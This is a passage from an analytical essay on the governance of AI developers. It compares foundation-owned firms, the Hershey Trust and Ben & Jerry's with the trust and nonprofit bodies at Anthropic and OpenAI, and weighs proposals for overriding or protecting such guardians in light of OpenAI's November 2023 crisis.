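The comparison with family-owned companies is more informative, since those owners also tend to plan for the long term. Foundation-owned companies still had steadier ownership and less debt. But after accounting for size and profits, the difference in closures and takeovers was too small to rule out chance. Some of the apparent effect of foundation ownership may come from having any committed owner.

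Foundations do not seem to harm the companies they own, although many economists would expect them to because they can't pocket the profits. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) looked at Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. Foundations are not always passive, either. In the 2018 study, their companies usually kept managers longer, but after a loss-making year managers were more likely to leave than at family firms. Industrial foundations helped pay for a later review of this research, *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), so studies by people without that funding would be useful.

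### What carries over to AI developers

Danish foundations usually keep control of their companies by funding growth from profits. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies with plenty of their own capital and enough cash flow to fund much of their expansion. Leading AI developers are in nearly the opposite position because they depend on outside investors.

Special voting stock solves part of this problem. The Hershey Trust controlled over 75% of the votes with only about 30% of the shares, as Klick and Sitkoff note, and Anthropic's Trust likewise keeps its board seats however much stock the company sells. But a company that needs new money can still come under pressure to change its terms each time it raises some, as OpenAI did when SoftBank wanted the profit cap removed. Companies that fund themselves from profits rarely face this pressure.

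Danish foundations also have an easier job, because their main goal is to preserve the company, which managers and employees generally want too. An AI developer's guardian may have to hold the company back, or even let it fail, and a high survival rate among Danish businesses is very little evidence that guardians can do that. Ben & Jerry's is closer to this situation, because its directors were willing to lose sales for the sake of the mission. Their board had no open conflict for 21 years, but when one began, it lasted less than five more years.

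AI developers have also had much less time to get used to their governance structures. Many Danish companies were decades old and had established products and habits before a foundation took over. Anthropic's Trust got its board seats while the company was still growing very fast, and it may face its hardest decision within a few years.

The biggest difference may be how much of a company's value a court can preserve during a case. Hershey's value was largely in its factories and brands, which stayed where they were while Judge Morgan considered the case, and its workers wanted him to stop the sale. OpenAI's staff were on the other side in 2023 and were ready to leave within days. A judge could freeze a sale of OpenAI as quickly as Morgan froze Hershey's, but could not order the researchers to stay until the case was over.

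## Should anyone be able to override the guardian?

Someone should probably be able to override the guardian, because guardians can go wrong and nobody has yet run one at a leading AI company for long. But the people most eager to use an override are usually those who would profit from the decision the guardian wants to stop. An override is therefore safest if it requires the consent of someone who wouldn't profit and takes too long to be used to settle a particular dispute.

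### The case for an override

A company can't pay guardians according to how much good they do for humanity, the way it can pay managers according to profit. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because they answer to no one and have no financial reason to do the job well. They may become passive, fall under the influence of managers, or use the company for a cause of their own. If they also choose their successors, these problems can last for decades.

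At Ben & Jerry's, the directors tried to end sales in the occupied West Bank, and Unilever responded by making those sales permanent. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. Nobody in 2000 expected the board's future members to fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the two scholars think the risk at OpenAI will likewise grow as unknown people replace today's directors. The example is good evidence that guardians can misjudge a situation. It is weaker evidence that an override would help the mission, since Unilever would have used one to keep the ice cream on sale. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

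Another reason to keep a way to change these designs is that they are new. UA.News reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its structure as having no direct precedent among public companies. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years. A company that made such a design impossible to change would be unable to correct a serious mistake in it.

Investors might also refuse to fund a company if they could never remove its guardian. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither company has a guardian. The lack of an override may lower the price investors will pay or discourage founders from setting up a guardian, but it has not prevented OpenAI from raising very large sums.

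The strongest argument for an override is that a few trustees who answer to nobody should not control an AI company forever. If AI becomes as capable as these companies expect, whoever controls one of them could have great power over everyone else. But an override helps only if the people who can use it are more accountable than the guardian. Letting four founders overrule four trustees, even with the employees' help, would not make control of AI much more democratic.

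### How an unused threat can stop a guardian

Stockholders have little reason to remove a guardian that agrees with them. They are most likely to consider it when the guardian costs them money, which may be when it is protecting the public. The guardian's decision would also be hard to defend. If it stops a model and no disaster follows, people can't tell whether it prevented one or was worried about nothing, but they can see the lost revenue in the next quarterly report.

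Suppose a guardian's trustees want to stop a model they consider dangerous. Holders of 75% of the votes can abolish the guardian, and the trustees expect 80% to vote for abolition if they block the release. The vote would take two months, after which a new board would release the model anyway, and no guardian would be left to examine the next one. If the trustees say nothing, the model comes out two months earlier but they keep their positions. So they say nothing, and they do the same with another model the following year. After ten years, nobody has used the override and the guardian still has all its powers under the charter, but it has never stopped a release.

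Real trustees would be less certain of the vote. Say they value stopping this model at 100 points and keeping their power for later disputes at 60. Acting gets them 160 points if they survive the vote and none if they lose it, while doing nothing gets them 60. They should act only if their chance of surviving is above 37.5%, since 37.5% of 160 is 60. But 60 may be too high a value for keeping their power. Trustees who back down in every important dispute are saving their power for disputes that don't matter much, and if they realized this, they would take more risks.

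Fried and Reiter reply that a supermajority of stockholders is unlikely to oppose the trustees strongly when humanity is really in danger, and that even stockholders who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. On this view, the threat of an override mainly restrains trustees who are being unreasonable.

This is plausible when the danger is obvious and would hurt stockholders too, but less so when the danger is uncertain or the trustees have seen confidential test results that stockholders have not. Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether it is good for society that OpenAI's investors cannot remove its guardians.

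### Who should hold it?

| Holder | Whose errors it guards against | Whose errors it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Guardians who waste money or pursue a private cause | Investors who accept public dangers for profit |
| Founders | Guardians who don't understand the company or who side with investors | The founders, whom the guardian may need to restrain |
| Employees | Guardians and founders who ignore what staff know about the technology | Staff who want growth because they own stock |
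| A court | Guardians who act in bad faith or break their own rules | Guardians who follow the rules but have poor judgment |
| A public official | Guardians who give in to the company | Officials with political aims, or a government that wants the technology for itself |

Requiring two groups to agree to an override is safer than relying on one, but only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each group would approve an unjustified override in one case out of five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve in only one case out of 25. If they share the same interests and information, both could approve in close to one case out of five. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. They are more like groups with shared interests and information, since many of them own stock and they build the models whose release might be in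 dispute.

Requiring a second group's approval also blocks some justified overrides. If each group would approve a justified override 80% of the time and they decide independently, both will approve it only 64% of the time.

Whether an override is acceptable depends on what the guardian is doing. If trustees wrongly stop a model, the company loses money and time, much of which it may recover later, but if stockholders wrongly remove the trustees, a dangerous model could do permanent harm. Leaving trustees in place would be more dangerous than removing them if they used their control of the board to deploy a powerful AI system for their own ends. A charter could therefore make it hard to overturn a decision to stop a model and easier to remove trustees who try to use the technology for themselves.

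### Changing the rules of the vote

People who accept that an override is needed can still try to make it harder to misuse. The table compares nine proposals with what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors gave way without a stockholder vote.

| Proposal | Way of ending the protection it addresses | Likely effect in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Amendment | None |
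| Waiting period | Amendment or merger | None, unless it also bound the directors |
| Public notice | Quiet amendment or conversion | None |
| Rules harder to weaken than to strengthen | Gradual amendment | None |
| Consent of an outside authority | Amendment, merger, or surrender by the guardian | Perhaps a better settlement |
| Golden share | Amendment, merger, or surrender by the guardian | Perhaps a better settlement |
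| Periodic renewal | Inaction | Little |
| Published trust agreement | Amendment by a hidden route | None |
| Contracts that don't reward a walkout | Departures, and surrender under pressure | Probably large |

A higher threshold protects a guardian from a temporary majority, but it also lets a small bloc keep a bad guardian in place. It doesn't protect the guardian when opinion is nearly unanimous. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, so the directors would have lost even a staff vote that required 85%.

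A waiting period might do more. If an override took effect six months after the vote, trustees who were sure to lose could still hold back a dangerous model for that long, publish their reasons and perhaps go to court. That would give the trustees in the example above a reason to act. Anthropic has already accepted a long delay elsewhere. According to Libnanews, the founders' special share survives for 450 days after too few founders remain. But a guardian that deserves removal would also get six more months. The charter could reduce that risk by letting the guardian keep existing restrictions in force during the waiting period but not dismiss executives or sell assets.

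A waiting period could have mattered in 2023 only if it had also prevented the directors from reinstating Altman for, say, 60 days. Employees would then have had little to gain from threatening to leave. But if they had left for Microsoft anyway, the directors could not have made the one concession that might have brought them back.

Public notice is a small burden, and it mainly prevents quiet changes like the one at xAI. As a listed company, Anthropic already has to disclose changes to its charter, so a notice rule would add most if it covered board seats that stay empty and changes to the trust agreement. Such a rule would not have helped OpenAI's board in 2023, since the dismissal was public within hours.

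A company can also make its protections easier to strengthen than to weaken. Delaware's rule on repealing supermajority clauses already does this to some extent. But mistakes can then accumulate, because 51% of votes today can add an 85% requirement that 84% could not later repeal. People would also disagree about which changes weaken a guardian, so someone neutral would have to decide. For example, expanding a trust from five members to nine could bring in expertise or leave the most critical trustees in a small minority.

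### Consent from outside the company

These voting rules address attempts to remove the guardian against its will. Requiring an outside authority's consent would also cover a guardian that gives up its own power. For example, OpenAI's Foundation can currently surrender its special stock after notifying California, but it couldn't do so alone if the state had to agree. Such a rule slows the company down, and the official who decides may consent too easily or have other priorities, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did when he protected jobs at Hershey.

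If new OpenAI directors had needed an attorney general's approval in 2023, the old board could not have settled the crisis so quickly. The attorney general would have faced the same pressure to save the company, but might have objected to Microsoft's part in screening board candidates.

A golden share is a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. Governments have often kept one when they privatized a company. At an AI company, a body chosen by voters or their representatives could hold it and veto changes to the guardian's powers, mergers, and moves to another state. This would suit Anthropic, whose Trust probably has no attorney general supervising it. The drawback is lasting political influence over a technology that governments want for their own purposes, including war. A veto that covered only changes to the guardian, and not the company's products, would limit this influence.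 In 2023 the holder could have refused to let OpenAI's directors give up any formal powers, but it could not have made the staff stay.

Fan and Nguyen propose a broader rule, an amendment to corporate law that would require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Stockholders could not vote to abolish it, and employees who left one startup for another would find a similar committee there. This partly answers Fried and Reiter's concern that guardians at one or two companies achieve little if competitors take up the profitable work those guardians reject. But a committee of directors elected by investors would be much less independent than a guardian, and a law limited to startups might not have covered the subsidiary Microsoft set up to hire OpenAI's staff.

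### Renewal and publication

Periodic renewal would put the guardian's future to a vote at fixed intervals, such as every ten years. This could end a guardian that does nothing, and because the date is set in advance, the vote is less likely to fall in the middle of a dispute. But trustees might avoid controversy as the date approached, as they would under any other threat of removal. The rule for low turnout also matters a lot, because opponents would have to organize to end a guardian that continues by default, but could end one that lapses by default by not voting.

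A company can also renew the guardian's members rather than its powers. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this has mixed effects. Short terms leave trustees little time to become loyal to managers. But studies suggest that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners", which is unlikely in a job that lasts a year. A single six-year term without reappointment might be better, because trustees would have time to learn the work and would not need to please their colleagues to be reappointed. But an unsuitable trustee would be harder to replace. Neither kind of renewal would have made much difference in the five days of OpenAI's crisis.

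According to loops, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement by early October 2026. Publishing it would show the public who can override the Trust and how easily, and therefore whether the trustees' silence might come from fear, but it would not prevent an override. It might also show the Trust's opponents the easiest way to attack it, although the founders and largest investors presumably know this already. Publication would not have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because investors and employees already knew that the nonprofit was in control.

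### Contracts with staff and suppliers

Changes to pay and supply contracts address the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests linking the number of shares that employees receive, typically after three years, to goals for AI safety. Whoever measured safety would then have great influence over everyone's pay. According to the chapter, an outside referee like Anthropic's Trust would be the most trustworthy choice. But employees would then have a financial reason to want lenient trustees. Some dangers would also take much longer than three years to appear, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait for their shares.

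Paying staff more in cash and less in stock would leave them with less to lose in a crisis. Startups rarely have enough cash for this, so the chapter describes two unusual ways to borrow it. A company would not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. "FLY paper" is cheap debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce the other stockholders' share of the company. Both depend on lenders who will accept a lower return for the sake of the mission, and according to the chapter, there are probably too few of them.

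Supply contracts could make a mass departure harder to arrange. For example, an AI company could license its technology to a partner on the condition that the licence ends if the partner hires more than a tenth of the company's staff within six months. Under such a contract, Microsoft could still have offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, but hiring them would have ended its right to use the models they had built. The offer would have been worth much less to Microsoft, and employees would have had more reason to doubt it.

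A clause like this also has drawbacks. Microsoft might have invested less or demanded something in return, and competition authorities may object to terms that discourage one company from hiring another's workers. The clause would also weaken a useful check on bad guardians, because employees who threaten to leave are sometimes right. A company that makes walkouts harder therefore has more reason to give its staff a lawful role in an override, alongside someone who doesn't own its stock.
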